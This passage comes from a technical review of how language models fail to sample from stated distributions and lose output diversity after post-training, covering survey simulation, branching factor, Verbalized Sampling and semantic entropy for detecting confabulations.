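At temperature T, the ratio between two tokens' probabilities is exp(gap/T), where the gap is the difference between their raw scores. For the 70/30 target, the gap between A and B was 14.75, which makes A about 2.5 million times as likely as B at temperature 1. At temperature 2, the highest OpenAI's interface allows, A would still be about 1,600 times as likely. A 70/30 split needs a ratio of 7/3, whose natural logarithm is 0.85, so the temperature would have to be about 17 (14.75/0.85).

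A temperature that high would also spread probability over the rest of the vocabulary. Gu, De and colleagues (2026) tried temperatures up to 10 in similar tests in *The Illusion of Stochasticity in LLMs*. The samples still failed to match the target, and many answers were malformed. For a 50/50 target, no temperature works, because dividing two unequal scores by the same number never makes them equal.

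Stating the target made the problem worse. Without the 70/30 instruction, the gap between A and B was only 6.50.

### Ten ways of asking

Jang and colleagues then tried ten prompts on five target distributions: a fair coin, a 70/30 split, five equal options, and two uneven splits among five options. Always giving the most probable answer would produce an average distance of 0.54 from these targets. Choosing evenly among the options would produce 0.18.

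| Prompt | Average distance |
|---|---|
| One answer per call, plain request | 0.52 |
| … with a report of the model's past errors | 0.47 |
| … with an apology for unclear instructions | 0.48 |
| … with the errors described in the third person | 0.50 |
| … with a warning about mode collapse | 0.52 |
| … with 20 example draws | 0.50 |
| … with silent step-by-step reasoning | 0.43 |
| … with a sampling algorithm to follow | 0.48 |
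| A list of 20 draws in one call | 0.03 |
| The probabilities themselves, in one call | 0.03 |

The model follows a standard sampling algorithm, in which it writes down a random number between 0 and 1 and picks the option whose range contains it. For the 70/30 split, A has the range from 0 to 0.7. GPT-4o's numbers all fell between 0.23 and 0.65, so it always picked A. On two of the five-way targets, most of its answers weren't the option whose range contained its number.

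The lists scored well but were not random. For each target, the ten lists were in nearly the same order, and those for the coin mostly alternated heads and tails. For five equal options, the 200 entries matched the target exactly, which independent fair draws would do about once in 28,000 attempts. Asking for a list of one draw scored about as badly as a plain request. When GPT-4o gave probabilities instead of a list, an ordinary random-number program drew the samples.

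Describing a distribution is the easier task here, because the prompt already contains the probabilities and the model only has to copy them. Jang and colleagues accept this, but reply that the difference matters because the software people build depends on the harder task. That is a good practical argument, but copying numbers from a prompt is little evidence of what a model knows. Survey questions test that knowledge better, since the prompt doesn't contain the answer.

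### Newer models

Jang and colleagues repeated the tests on five more models. The last column averages their results for plain requests on the same five targets.

| Model | Favorite number from 1 to 100 | Share of calls | Average distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 42 | 78% | 0.52 |
| GPT-5.4 | 73 | 11% | 0.29 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 42 | 91% | 0.35 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 1 | 33% | 0.39 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 47 | 100% | 0.47 |
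| Llama-3.3-70B | 53 | 89% | 0.47 |

GPT-5.4 is much less concentrated than the others and used 59 of the hundred numbers, but it was further from the targets than a program that ignored them and chose evenly. The improvement also doesn't extend to every request, since GPT-5.5's coin flips were lopsided. All five newer models came within 0.05 of every target when they wrote lists.

Gu and colleagues showed how such a bias could cause harm. They told three Gemini models to act as a security guard who inspects one of four servers, choosing each with equal probability, and repeated the request 1,024 times. An attacker who watches the guard will target the server it inspects least. The attack succeeds 75% of the time against a guard that chooses evenly. It would succeed 96.6% of the time against Gemini 3 Flash, and 99.9% against Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3.5 Flash, because both left one server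 almost unguarded.

The favorites also depend on the order of the options. Gu and colleagues tested a model that preferred "up" when the prompt listed "left, right, up, down, fire", but preferred "left" and "right" when "up" and "down" came first.

### What instruction training changes

Renda and colleagues had only one instruction-tuned model to compare with its original. Jang and colleagues compared three pairs of base and instruction-tuned models on the same five targets:

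| Model | Base | Instruction-tuned |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.19 | 0.34 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.20 | 0.45 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.20 | 0.54 |

They also tested OLMo-2, whose developers released a version from every stage of training. The distance was 0.24 for the base model, 0.32 after training on example answers, 0.41 after training on preferences between answers, and 0.44 after reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers. Each stage builds on the one before, so these figures don't show how much damage any stage would do alone. More training isn't harmful in itself, since Qwen2.5-Coder, which continued training from the Qwen base model on trillions of tokens of ordinary text and code, had a distance of 0.17.

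The comparison between pairs may favor the base models, because they received three worked examples in the prompt and the tuned models received none, and examples helped in the 2023 study. Jang and colleagues therefore ran a further experiment with the same prompt throughout. They took the difference between the weights of the base and tuned Qwen models and added increasing amounts of it to the base model. The distance rose from 0.20 with none of the difference to 0.29 with half, 0.46 with all of it and 0.52 with 125%.

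The base models' low scores are harder to interpret, because their averages of 0.19 to 0.20 are almost the same as the 0.18 that a model would score by choosing evenly and ignoring the target. On the 70/30 split they scored 0.03 to 0.15, where an even choice would score 0.20, so they did use the stated probabilities to some extent. On the uneven five-way splits, however, they were about as far off as an even choice. The results are good evidence that instruction training concentrates the distribution, but much weaker evidence that base models can sample from a stated distribution and lose the ability later.

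Gu and colleagues found the same concentration in the token probabilities. When asked for a random digit, the base version of OLMo3-7B gave no digit a probability above 14%, while the reasoning version gave the digit 3 a probability of 69%.

### Whether a model should be able to sample

A language model is a fixed calculation and produces no randomness of its own, so expecting it to flip coins may seem unfair. People are also bad at producing random numbers, and *FLIPS* (2026), a paper on identifying models by their pseudo-random sequences, cites a finding that ChatGPT-3.5 was better at it than humans.

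As Jang and colleagues point out, the software that picks each token already uses a random-number generator, so the model doesn't have to supply the randomness. A model that gave the token A a probability of 0.7 and B a probability of 0.3 would sample perfectly at temperature 1. The model fails because it calculates those probabilities incorrectly.

Arabi, Smith and Yadav (2026), in *Sample What You Say*, show that training can partly correct it. For a coin that should land heads with probability 0.005, a small Qwen model gave heads a probability of 0.678. They trained it by drawing a group of answers to each prompt and rewarding each answer separately:

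reward = 2 × (target probability of the answer − share of the other answers that are the same)

Suppose the target is 70/30 and 19 of 21 answers are A. The reward is 2 × (0.7 − 18/20), or −0.4, for each A and 2 × (0.3 − 1/20), or 0.5, for each B, so B becomes more likely. After training, the model gave heads a probability of 0.041, which is far closer to the target than before but still eight times too high.

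On types of distribution absent from training, the trained model's median distance was still 0.38 after subtracting the distance that a perfect sampler would show by chance. The method also works only if the model's answers already vary before training. If every answer in a group is A, all the rewards are equal, and the model learns nothing because training uses only the differences between them. If a model answered B as rarely as GPT-4o did, nearly every group would be all A.

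One-word answers are the easiest case. Longer answers can begin with the same token, as Gu and colleagues note of "move left" and "move right", so the first token's probability doesn't always determine which answer the model gives. A reasoning model may determine its answer in its working text, in which case the random choice has to happen there and no single token's probability controls the result.

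The simplest remedy is to give the model a random number. Gu and colleagues found that leading models can turn supplied random numbers into samples from a standard target distribution, though this can fail when the conversion is complicated. The tests in *Mutual Debiasing via Dual-Seed Comparison for Probabilistic Sampling in Large Language Models* (2026) include another approach, in which the model writes a random string of 16 characters and bases its choice on that string. Even with only one bit of entropy per character, the string would have 16 bits if the characters were independent, which is more than enough for a coin flip. The model would still have to convert the string into heads or tails without bias.

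### Simulated survey respondents

A model's failure to produce the right distribution matters more in silicon sampling than in coin flips, since most people who need a coin flip can use a coin. In silicon sampling, researchers use a model in place of people. They describe a person in the prompt, ask the model to answer as that person, and treat the answers to many such prompts as a survey.

Jang and colleagues tested this on 100 questions from OpinionQA, a dataset of Pew Research Center surveys. GPT-4o answered each question as 100 different personas, each with a stated race, sex, age, education, income and party. The average distance from the real answers was 0.46. A single request to describe how the American public would answer gave a distance of 0.22, and Verbalized Sampling, a similar prompting method, gave 0.23. Drawing the personas from the people who had answered each question didn't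 help; the distance was 0.48.

In a smaller test, GPT-4o was called 50 times for each of 100 combinations of persona and question, and for 57 combinations it gave the same answer every time. A persona with six traits stands for thousands of people who disagree with each other, but the model gives nearly all of them the same answer, a level of consistency that might be realistic for one person.

The advantage of describing is fairly robust. It held on three smaller open models and on the 25 questions that GPT-4o described worst, where its descriptions were closer to the survey than its personas were (distances of 0.34 and 0.49). But a distance of 0.22 is still a large error, because it puts more than a fifth of the public in the wrong answer category. Pew also publishes its results, so part of the success may be recall, and nobody can check a description of a population that has never been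 surveyed.

For simulations that need a separate answer from each persona, Jang and colleagues propose randomly varying the order of the options, the phrasing of the question and the position of the persona in the prompt. This reduced the distance from 0.46 to 0.36 without extra calls. Changes to spacing and punctuation had almost no effect.

They acknowledge that almost any extra spread would bring such concentrated answers closer to the survey, so they checked whether the new variation was more than noise. The correlation between the simulated and real gaps between Democrats and Republicans rose from 0.57 to 0.68, but 25 questions are too few to rule out chance. Better evidence comes from two open models, where the combined answers were closer to the model's own description of the public than to an even spread. The answers still aren't samples from one distribution, because the variety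 comes from mixing wordings, as it did in GPT-5.5's pooled English and Chinese coin flips.

*Beyond Averages* (Moon, Kim and colleagues, 2026) avoided the problem of recall by using an unpublished 2010 experiment on how Korean shoppers buy instant noodles. The models reproduced the differences between experimental conditions reasonably well. But for the number of packs bought, every model was further from the human distribution than a baseline that pooled everyone's answers and ignored the conditions, even though some models matched the average well. The baseline is demanding because it uses the human data that a simulation is supposed to replace.

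### Described preferences and simulated tastes

If describing is the better method, different models should at least give similar descriptions. *Evaluating LLM-Generated Preference Distributions* (Huang, Diggans and colleagues, 2026) asked nine open models for the probability that a traveler would choose each of 300 US airports, and ran smaller tests on restaurants and products. It did not compare the results with real choices, so it measures stability and agreement rather than accuracy.

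Asking the model to describe the distribution again produced far more variety than sampling from it. When asked 300 times at temperature 1 for one destination from Indianapolis, Llama-3.3-70B named only two airports, both in Chicago, while a single description included about 35. The most probable destinations also stayed fairly stable across the model's repeated descriptions.

Results differed widely between models. Llama models with 70 billion and 405 billion parameters had the same top destination for only 6 of 20 traveler personas. At most one of the two can be right about the other 14, so a stable and detailed description may still be wrong. A single model's described distribution and its token probabilities can also favor different answers to the same survey question, and *Speak vs. Know* (2026) measures how often this happens.

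Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Tastes without distinction*, did have human answers to compare with. They gave three models the characteristics of 9,249 people from a 2012 US survey and generated 554,940 simulated respondents, who said which of 17 musical genres they liked. These are some of the percentages who liked each genre:

| Genre | Survey | GPT-4.1 | DeepSeek R1 | Claude 3.7 Sonnet |
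|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classic rock | 51 | 96 | 95 | 99 |
| Gospel | 26 | 86 | 89 | 76 |
| Folk | 19 | 82 | 61 | 45 |
| Hip-hop | 19 | 18 | 19 | 24 |
| Opera | 10 | 5 | 11 | 5 |

The models must also have the wrong probabilities for many genres, because concentration on the most common answer can't explain the inflated figures. Classic rock was the only genre that more than half of the real respondents liked, so if every persona gave the majority's answer, the simulated respondents would like fewer genres than the real ones.

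Concentration may explain another of the errors, the exaggerated differences between groups. If 45% of men and 55% of women like something, a model that always gives each group's majority answer turns a gap of 10 points into one of 100. In the survey, women were about 11 points more likely than comparable men to like Broadway musicals. Among the simulated respondents, the gap was about 56 points.

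The simulated respondents also combined genres in ways that real people don't. Ma and colleagues measured how strongly liking one genre went with liking another, on a scale from 0 to 1, for all 136 pairs. The average strength was similar in the survey and the simulation (0.26 and 0.25), but the strengths of individual pairs were almost unrelated, with a correlation of 0.06. The strength for blues and classic rock was 0.40 in the survey and 0.04 in the simulation, while for hip-hop and bluegrass it was 0.07 in the survey and 0.61 in the simulation. Combining three models with different tendencies may have distorted some of these figures. Asking a model for the percentage of people who like each genre would not fix the problem, because those percentages don't show which tastes go together.

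## Comparing models before and after post-training

Nearly all the repetitive models in the sampling studies had been through post-training. Comparing them with their base models can show whether post-training narrowed the distribution, but seldom shows how, because developers make several changes at once. They usually train the model on example answers, on people's preferences and on tasks with checkable answers, and add a chat format. To separate the effects of these changes, researchers need checkpoints saved between the stages, or experiments that change one thing at a time.

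### A name and a mistaken cause

The term "mode collapse" comes from generative adversarial networks, image generators that can end up producing only a few kinds of picture. Conjecture's *Mysteries of mode collapse* (2022), a post by a researcher who writes as janus, was an influential early use of the term for language models. It compares davinci, an early OpenAI base model, with text-davinci-002, which OpenAI had trained to follow instructions. When janus asked for a random integer between 0 and 100, davinci spread its probability fairly evenly, with slightly more on 42, while text-davinci-002 put far more on 97 than on any other number. When asked "are bugs real?", text-davinci-002 kept replying that there is no one answer, often with a probability above 99% for each token. If janus rewrote part of the reply, the model usually still produced nearly the same ending.

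The original title named reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) as the cause. In RLHF, people compare outputs, a reward model learns to predict their preferences, and the language model learns to write what the reward model scores highly. But janus later heard from several sources that OpenAI had not used RLHF on text-davinci-002, and added a correction. OpenAI had instead trained the model on highly rated example outputs. Its base model was probably the later code-davinci-002 rather than davinci, so the comparison had mixed up two base models as well as two kinds of training.

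A follow-up post from Conjecture, *rlhf does not appear to differentially cause mode collapse*, adds text-davinci-003 to the comparison, which OpenAI did train with RLHF. It did not collapse onto the number 97, and across four random-number prompts the base model's entropy was not consistently higher than that of the trained models. One commenter objected that text-davinci-003 was by far the narrower of the two in practice, because it kept writing cheerful verse no matter what kind of poem he asked for.

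Both may be right, because next-token entropy can stay high despite this kind of repetition. The original post includes an anecdote from Paul Christiano, then at OpenAI, about a model trained so hard toward positive sentiment that its stories kept ending in wedding parties. Such a model can have many plausible next words at every step even if every story ends with a wedding.

### The branching factor

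Yang, Li and Holtzman (2025), in *LLM Probability Concentration*, measured the narrowing of whole outputs with the branching factor, the effective number of plausible next tokens averaged over an output:

B(x) = exp( H(y₁, …, y_N | x) / N )

H is the entropy of the distribution over complete outputs, and N is their length in tokens. If a model has eight equally likely first tokens and then writes two more tokens with certainty, it has eight possible outputs and a branching factor of 2, the cube root of 8.

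There are too many possible outputs to list, so Yang and colleagues estimated H from 50 samples per prompt, at temperature 1 and top-p 0.9. For short outputs, they calculated the entropy of the next-token distribution at each step and averaged the results. For long outputs, they divided the text's negative log-probability by the text's length, which approaches the same average as the text grows.

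In the Llama-2 and Llama-3 families, the base models' branching factors were typically two to five times those of the post-trained versions. The gap was widest at the start of an output, where the two could be as far apart as 12 for the base model and 1.2 for the post-trained one. Post-training also affected the branching factor more than model size, model generation or the amount of information in the prompt did.

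The branching factor usually fell as an output grew longer, in both base and post-trained models. To find out why, Yang and colleagues replaced the beginning of an output with random tokens and let the model continue. The branching factor jumped and then fell again. Since only the preceding text had changed, this is good evidence that the text a model generates narrows its options for what comes next, and that the decline does not require post-training. Post-training lowers the starting level and makes the early drop steeper.

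Small differences in branching factor compound over many tokens. On science and mathematics questions at temperature 0.6, the branching factor was 1.31 for the base Llama-3-70B and 1.28 for the Instruct version, which makes a tenfold difference in the effective number of outputs over 100 tokens. In the same test, moving from the default sampling settings to the least restrictive ones lowered the base model's accuracy by 19% and the Instruct model's by 3%. Yang and colleagues conclude that post-trained models typically lose less than 10%, but Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct lost 20%, compared with 31% for its base model.

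They also suggest that post-training mostly steers a model onto narrow paths that the base model already has. In their test, Llama-3-70B wrote the text, but the much smaller Llama-3-8B-Instruct supplied one word whenever the larger model's top token had a low probability. These words came mostly near the beginning of the text, and the branching factor fell. This shows that a few well-placed words can put a base model on a narrow path, but not that post-training works by finding those words.

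### Which stage loses the variety

Supervised fine-tuning trains a model on example answers. Direct preference optimization (DPO) then trains it on pairs of answers, raising the probability of the preferred one relative to the other. Yang and colleagues measured how each stage changed OLMo-2's branching factor on a story-writing task. In the model with 7 billion parameters, supervised fine-tuning reduced the branching factor by 42% and DPO by 21%. In the model with 13 billion, supervised fine-tuning reduced it by 15% and DPO by 26%. OLMo-2's checkpoints had also moved steadily further from the stated targets in the tests of random choice.

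In a separate set of checkpoints, supervised fine-tuning lowered the branching factor from 4.05 to 2.35. Further training with either DPO or PPO, a standard RLHF algorithm, lowered it to 2.17. A version of DPO that repeatedly collects new preferences on the model's latest outputs lowered it less. Yang and colleagues suspect that the fresh outputs helped, but PPO also learns from fresh outputs, so they can't be the whole explanation.

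Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, made the most detailed comparison of stages. They followed three versions of Olmo 3 built on the same 7-billion-parameter base model. Think learned from two teacher models' texts to reason before answering, Instruct learned from a wider range of sources to answer directly, and RL-Zero went straight to reinforcement learning. The researchers drew 16 outputs per prompt on 15 tasks and measured the average distance between the embeddings of the final answers. The changes below are percentages of the base model's average distance.

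| Version | Supervised fine-tuning | DPO | Reinforcement learning | Variety left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| RL-Zero | none | none | −7 | 93% |

Instruct's supervised fine-tuning started from the Think model that had already been through that stage, and variety rose from 38% of the base model's to 62%. This is evidence that supervised fine-tuning can add variety as well as remove it. Karouzos and colleagues conclude that the training data determines the collapse, but the table can't establish that because Think and Instruct also differ in starting point and answer format.

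RL-Zero's 93% is also weaker evidence than it looks, since the RL-Zero models may have kept their variety partly because the training changed them so little. On grade-school mathematics problems, they were right on the first attempt 49 to 61% of the time, compared with 56% for the base model and 93% for Think.

In one experiment, Karouzos and colleagues isolated a possible cause, writing out reasoning, by keeping the Think models' weights fixed and making them answer without it. On six tasks with checkable answers, accuracy fell by 8 to 32% but variety hardly changed, so writing out reasoning was not what made the final answers alike.

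Some of the lost variety had no value to the user. When Karouzos and colleagues counted only correct outputs, 83% of the decline remained on an instruction-following test but only 38% on a programming test, where much of the base model's variety was mistakes. In creative writing, Think and Instruct lost 63% of the base model's variety, but a judge model chose their stories over the base model's more than 97% of the time.

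### A preference for familiar text

Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, a different group from the one behind NoveltyBench, argue that preference training would narrow the distribution even if it worked perfectly. They blame typicality bias, a tendency of raters to prefer familiar text. Their argument writes the reward for an output as its real usefulness u plus a bonus for being typical:

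r(x, y) = u(x, y) + α ln p₀(y | x)

Here p₀ is the model before preference training, and α is the strength of the raters' bias. RLHF usually balances the reward against a penalty for moving away from p₀. If β is the weight of that penalty, the best possible distribution is proportional to p₀(y | x) × exp(r/β). Substituting the reward gives

p*(y | x) ∝ p₀(y | x)^γ × exp(u(x, y)/β), with γ = 1 + α/β

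If several answers are equally useful, the last factor is the same for all of them, and training raises their old probabilities to the power γ. This is equivalent to lowering the temperature to 1/γ, applied to whole outputs. Suppose three equally good jokes have probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. With γ = 3, these become 0.78, 0.17 and 0.05 after normalization. The raters' preference for the familiar favors some equally good answers over others, and it has the most influence where there are many such answers.

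To check that raters have this bias, Zhang and colleagues took 6,874 pairs of answers with equal correctness scores from HelpSteer, a public dataset of ratings. Raters tended to rate the answer that was more probable under a base model as more helpful, with an estimated α of 0.57 for one base model and 0.65 for another. The association is clear, but equally correct answers can still differ in clarity, and a clearer answer may be both more probable and actually more helpful.

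The size of the effect is much less certain. Zhang and colleagues estimated α from the log-probability per token, while the formula uses the log-probability of the whole output. With β = 0.1, an α of 0.57 would give γ = 6.7, which would sharpen the distribution drastically. If raters respond to the average log-probability per token in a 200-token answer, α has to be divided by 200, and γ is only 1.03.

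Sharpening also preserves the ranking of answers, because a larger probability is still larger after both are raised to the same power. Typicality bias alone should therefore make the earlier model's most likely answers even more likely. But in the 2022 tests, text-davinci-002's ranking of random numbers seemed unrelated to that of either candidate base model, so something in its training had changed which numbers were most likely.

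### Asking for answers with probabilities

Zhang and colleagues propose Verbalized Sampling, a remedy that needs no training. The prompt asks the model for several responses, such as five, with a probability for each. It can also ask for responses from the tail, with probabilities below 0.10. They reason that the model still gives its most typical reply, but when the request is for a distribution of jokes, that reply is a varied set rather than the single most typical joke. In the tests on survey questions, the answers from this prompt were much closer to the public's than those from simulated people.

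In creative writing, it raised embedding-based diversity to between 1.6 and 2.1 times that of a direct request. Human raters also scored pairs of outputs from 1 (very similar) to 4 (very dissimilar):

| Prompt | Jokes | Poems | Stories |
|---|---|---|---|
| One answer per request | 1.83 | 1.90 | 2.74 |
| Plain list | 2.93 | 2.07 | 2.76 |
| Verbalized Sampling | 3.01 | 2.39 | 3.06 |

Asking for a list accounts for nearly all of the improvement on jokes, but asking for probabilities as well seems to add some further improvement on poems and stories.

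*No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) includes an independent comparison that is less favorable to Verbalized Sampling. On simple questions with many valid answers, GPT-4o found 93% of the valid answers within 100 attempts when given a plain request for all of them, and 78% when given the original Verbalized Sampling prompt. Part of the gap arose because one request was in the user's message and the other was in the system prompt. When both were in the same place, the results were mixed.

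Zhang and colleagues also tested Verbalized Sampling on a poem task at different training stages of Tulu-3, a post-trained version of Llama-3.1-70B. The base model's diversity was 45%. With a direct request, diversity fell to 21% after supervised fine-tuning and 11% after DPO, but with Verbalized Sampling it stayed at around 30%. The method could therefore still recover much of the base model's variety. But the answers in one list are not independent draws, so their variety doesn't show that single draws have become more varied.

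The main drawback is lower quality, which occurred with both the plain list and the basic form of Verbalized Sampling and was more pronounced in smaller models. Quality also declines when too many answers are requested at once. In larger models, variants that add step-by-step reasoning or several rounds of requests avoided the drop but required more text.

### Tracing Elias to the training data

If preference training only amplified what was already common, the story details that today's models repeat most should be common in their training data. Hamilton and Mimno (2026) tested this prediction in *Elias in the Lighthouse, Again?*. They collected 20,000 stories from four models by Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and the Allen Institute for AI, using five versions of the request "Write a story." A lighthouse appeared in 51% of the stories and the name Elias in 26.5%, and 88% contained at least one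 of eleven recurring words.

These are some of the rates per million words in the generated stories and in possible sources. The two training columns come from Olmo 3, the only one of the four models whose training data is public.

| Word | Generated stories | Published novels | Pre-training fiction | Post-training fiction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elias | 2,428 | 2.7 | 4.0 | 52.7 |
| Elara | 1,221 | 0.0 | 1.2 | 108 |
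| lighthouse | 3,005 | 5.5 | 4.6 | 10.1 |

Elias is more common in the post-training fiction than in the other sources, but about 46 times rarer than in the models' stories. Of 78,958 post-training stories, 3,053 (about 4%) contain at least one of the eleven words. This count overstates the number of lighthouse stories, because the eleven include ordinary words such as "baker" and "mayor".

Hamilton and Mimno conclude that frequency can't explain the pattern. They speculate that training steers models away from the copyrighted characters and adult content in many of the other stories, leaving harmless ones about lighthouse keepers. The share of stories with a recurring word does rise through the stages, from 3.0% in the supervised data to 8.0% in the DPO data and 10.9% in the reinforcement-learning data. But they counted only the preferred answer in each DPO pair. If Elias is just as common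 in the rejected answers, DPO would not directly make the model more likely to use the name.

The result counts against a simple version of the typicality explanation but doesn't refute it. A name's frequency across all fiction can differ from its probability after "Write a story". Preference training also usually follows supervised fine-tuning, so it could be strengthening a tendency the model learned at that earlier stage. Retraining Olmo 3 without the 3,053 stories would show whether they are the source, but Hamilton and Mimno did not do this.

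### Too uniform or too varied

Skobelev, Fithian and Han (2026), in *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs*, challenge the assumption that fine-tuning by its nature makes models repetitive. Their measure is the chance that two independent answers to the same prompt match, as in the study of characters' names, divided by the same chance for the target distribution:

R = C(model) / C(target)

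The model is too uniform if the ratio R is above 1 and too varied if it is below 1. If 90% of people answer yes to a question, two people chosen at random agree with probability 0.9² + 0.1², or 0.82. A model that answers yes half the time agrees with itself with probability 0.5, so R is 0.5/0.82, or 0.61. A model that answers yes 99% of the time has an R of 1.20. So when a model has seen too little data to learn the target, whether it is too uniform or too varied depends partly on where it started.

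Skobelev and colleagues fine-tuned four small instruction-tuned models from the Gemma and Qwen families on increasing amounts of human data. On three large surveys, three of the four models began with median ratios of 1.6 to 2.9, and all four ended close to 1. Programs were compared by structural similarity instead of exact match, and their ratios began between 0.74 and 1.64 and moved toward 1 from both sides. Because only the amount of data varied for each model, this is direct evidence that supervised fine-tuning can correct ratios that are too high or too low.

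They also prove that the gap between the two matching probabilities is at most the square root of the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much worse the model predicts the target than the target's own probabilities would. This bound guarantees the right level of variety if the fit becomes perfect, but it is loose for varied targets. If a target has 100 equally likely answers, its matching probability is 0.01. A divergence of only 0.01 allows a gap of 0.1, so the model could have as few as 9 effective answers.

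Like entropy, the ratio doesn't depend on which answers are common, so a ratio of 1 doesn't mean the answers are right. The remedy works only where developers have a sample of human answers to copy. Skobelev and colleagues accept that the objective of preference training may itself favor a narrower distribution, in which case more preference data would not help.

### Rewarding different answers

Training can also reward variety directly. *Forty Shades of Blue* presents MoDA, a method that gives the model a numbered role, such as "You are role 3". The model answers each prompt in six roles, and a reward model scores the quality of each answer. If the score reaches a threshold based on the original model's answers, the answer gets an extra reward for its distance from the nearest of the other five. Without a role number, the model is supposed to answer as usual.

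In 100 answers, Qwen3-8B named 18 different shades of blue before this training and 40 after it. On Infinity-Chat prompts not used in training, the average distance between answers rose from 0.13 to 0.48. Average accuracy on seven standard tests rose from 63% to 73%.

The researchers used role numbers when measuring variety but not when measuring accuracy, so the accuracy figure doesn't show that the varied answers are good. Two of the seven tests account for more than four fifths of the gain. The original model scored far higher on both when allowed to reason first, so MoDA may have taught it to use abilities it already had.

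The results were mixed where the researchers scored the varied answers themselves. Without reasoning, quality rose from 4.58 to 5.47 on NoveltyBench but fell slightly on both tests of scientific ideas. With reasoning, variety on NoveltyBench tripled while quality fell from 4.90 to 3.39.

The researchers also changed parts of the method one at a time, which gives better evidence of what caused the gain. Using role numbers without training helped much less. Training on quality alone produced less varied answers than using role numbers without training, and training on variety alone ruined accuracy when the model used the roles. Both rewards therefore seem necessary. The experiments don't show how to prevent collapse, since Qwen3-8B had already been through post-training when they began.

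MoDA's varied answers come from six different prompts, so they combine the output of six distributions. They can also share a new pattern that embedding distances don't reveal. When asked for a well-received book, the six roles produced six different titles instead of only *To Kill a Mockingbird*, but four of the titles contained "night": *The Night Fire*, *The Night Circus*, *The Night Tiger* and *The Midnight Library*.

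## Spread of answers as a measure of uncertainty

If a factual question has one right answer and a model gives ten different ones, at least nine of them are wrong. Many methods for catching errors therefore sample several answers, measure how much they disagree, and treat disagreement as a sign that the model is guessing. The repetition that post-training causes makes stories less varied, and it also makes errors harder to catch with these methods, because a model that always gives the same answer shows no disagreement even when that answer is wrong.

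The best-known measure is semantic entropy, the entropy over answer classes. *Semantic Uncertainty* (Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar, 2023) introduced it for language models. *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues, 2024) refined it and narrowed its purpose to finding confabulations, which are answers that are wrong and arbitrary. An answer is arbitrary if a different random seed would have changed it. For example, a model asked what the cancer drug sotorasib targets may output KRAS G12C (correct) on one draw and KRAS G12D (incorrect) on the next.

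### From ten answers to one number

Farquhar and colleagues sample ten answers at temperature 1, with top-p 0.9 and top-k 50. They also draw one answer at temperature 0.1, which they treat as the model's best attempt and grade as right or wrong.

A second model then groups the ten answers into classes by two-way entailment (each answer implies the other). It receives each answer together with the question, because "Paris" alone doesn't imply "The capital of France is Paris", but it does as a reply to "What is the capital of France?" The software compares each new answer with one member of every existing class and starts a new class if none match.

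The third step adds up the probabilities within each class. In an example by Kuhn and colleagues, a model answers "Paris" with probability 0.5, "It's Paris" with 0.4 and "London" with 0.1. The entropy over the three wordings is 0.94 nats. Grouping the first two into one class with probability 0.9 lowers the entropy to 0.33 nats.

If a service hides the token probabilities, each class's share of the sample can take their place. Farquhar and colleagues found that this count-based version worked about as well. Suppose ten answers all have different wordings but fall into classes of 7, 2 and 1. Their semantic entropy is

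H = −(0.7 ln 0.7 + 0.2 ln 0.2 + 0.1 ln 0.1) = 0.80 nats

or about 2.2 effective answers. The entropy over wordings is ln 10, or 2.30 nats, and it would be 2.30 even if all ten answers meant the same thing. As with any entropy from ten draws, the 0.80 probably understates the true value.

The two papers calculate the last step differently. The formula printed in 2023 averages −ln p(c) over the classes with equal weight, so a class seen once counts as much as one seen seven times. In the example, it gives 1.42 nats instead of 0.80. The 2024 formula weights each class by its probability, as the definition of entropy requires. It also uses each answer's average log-probability per token, so that long answers don't seem uncertain just because they are long. Farquhar and colleagues say this adjustment has had some success in practice but little theoretical justification.

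Graded variants measure how similar two answers are instead of deciding whether they match. *A Survey of Uncertainty Estimation Methods on Large Language Models* (Xia, Xu and colleagues, 2025) describes several. One of them, kernel language entropy, puts the similarities between all pairs of answers into a matrix and takes the entropy of its eigenvalues. For two answers with similarity s, the eigenvalues are (1 + s)/2 and (1 − s)/2. The entropy is 0 when s is 1, 0.69 when s is 0, and 0.56 when s is 0.5, so answers that partly agree give an intermediate uncertainty. If answers in the same class have a similarity of 1 and all other pairs have 0, the result equals the count-based semantic entropy.

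### How well the score separates right from wrong

Researchers test an uncertainty score by checking whether it is higher for wrong answers than for right ones. They usually summarize the result with AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen wrong answer has a higher uncertainty score than a randomly chosen right one, with ties counting as half. A perfect score has an AUROC of 1, and one that does no better than chance has 0.5. Suppose two wrong answers have entropies of 0.80 and 0, and two right answers have 0.33 and 0. The wrong answer has the higher entropy in two of the four possible pairs, ties in one and has the lower entropy in one, so the AUROC is 2.5/4, or 0.625.

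AUROC depends only on the order of the scores. Doubling every entropy would leave it unchanged, so a more accurate entropy estimate doesn't necessarily flag errors better. This helps explain why SHADE could count classes more accurately than simpler methods and still be slightly worse than plain entropy at finding wrong answers.

Kuhn and colleagues sampled ten answers per question from OPT-30B, a base model from Meta. On TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, the model's answers fell into 3.89 classes on average when it was wrong and 1.89 when it was right. The number of classes was therefore a good predictor of errors, and semantic entropy was a little better.

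In their 2024 tests, Farquhar and colleagues ran six instruction-tuned models on five sets of questions. They withheld any passages containing the answers because the models made too few mistakes when given them. Semantic entropy reached an AUROC of 0.79, compared with 0.69 for the entropy over wordings, 0.69 for a classifier trained on the model's internal state, and 0.70 for P(True), which asks the model whether its own answer is true. The average for semantic entropy stayed between 0.78 and 0.81 across model families and sizes.

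They also adapted the method to longer texts. GPT-4 wrote biographies of 21 little-known people, and software extracted 150 claims from them. For each claim, a model wrote questions that the claim would answer, and GPT-4 answered each question three more times. The average entropy of the answers identified false claims better than asking GPT-4 directly whether each claim was likely to be true.

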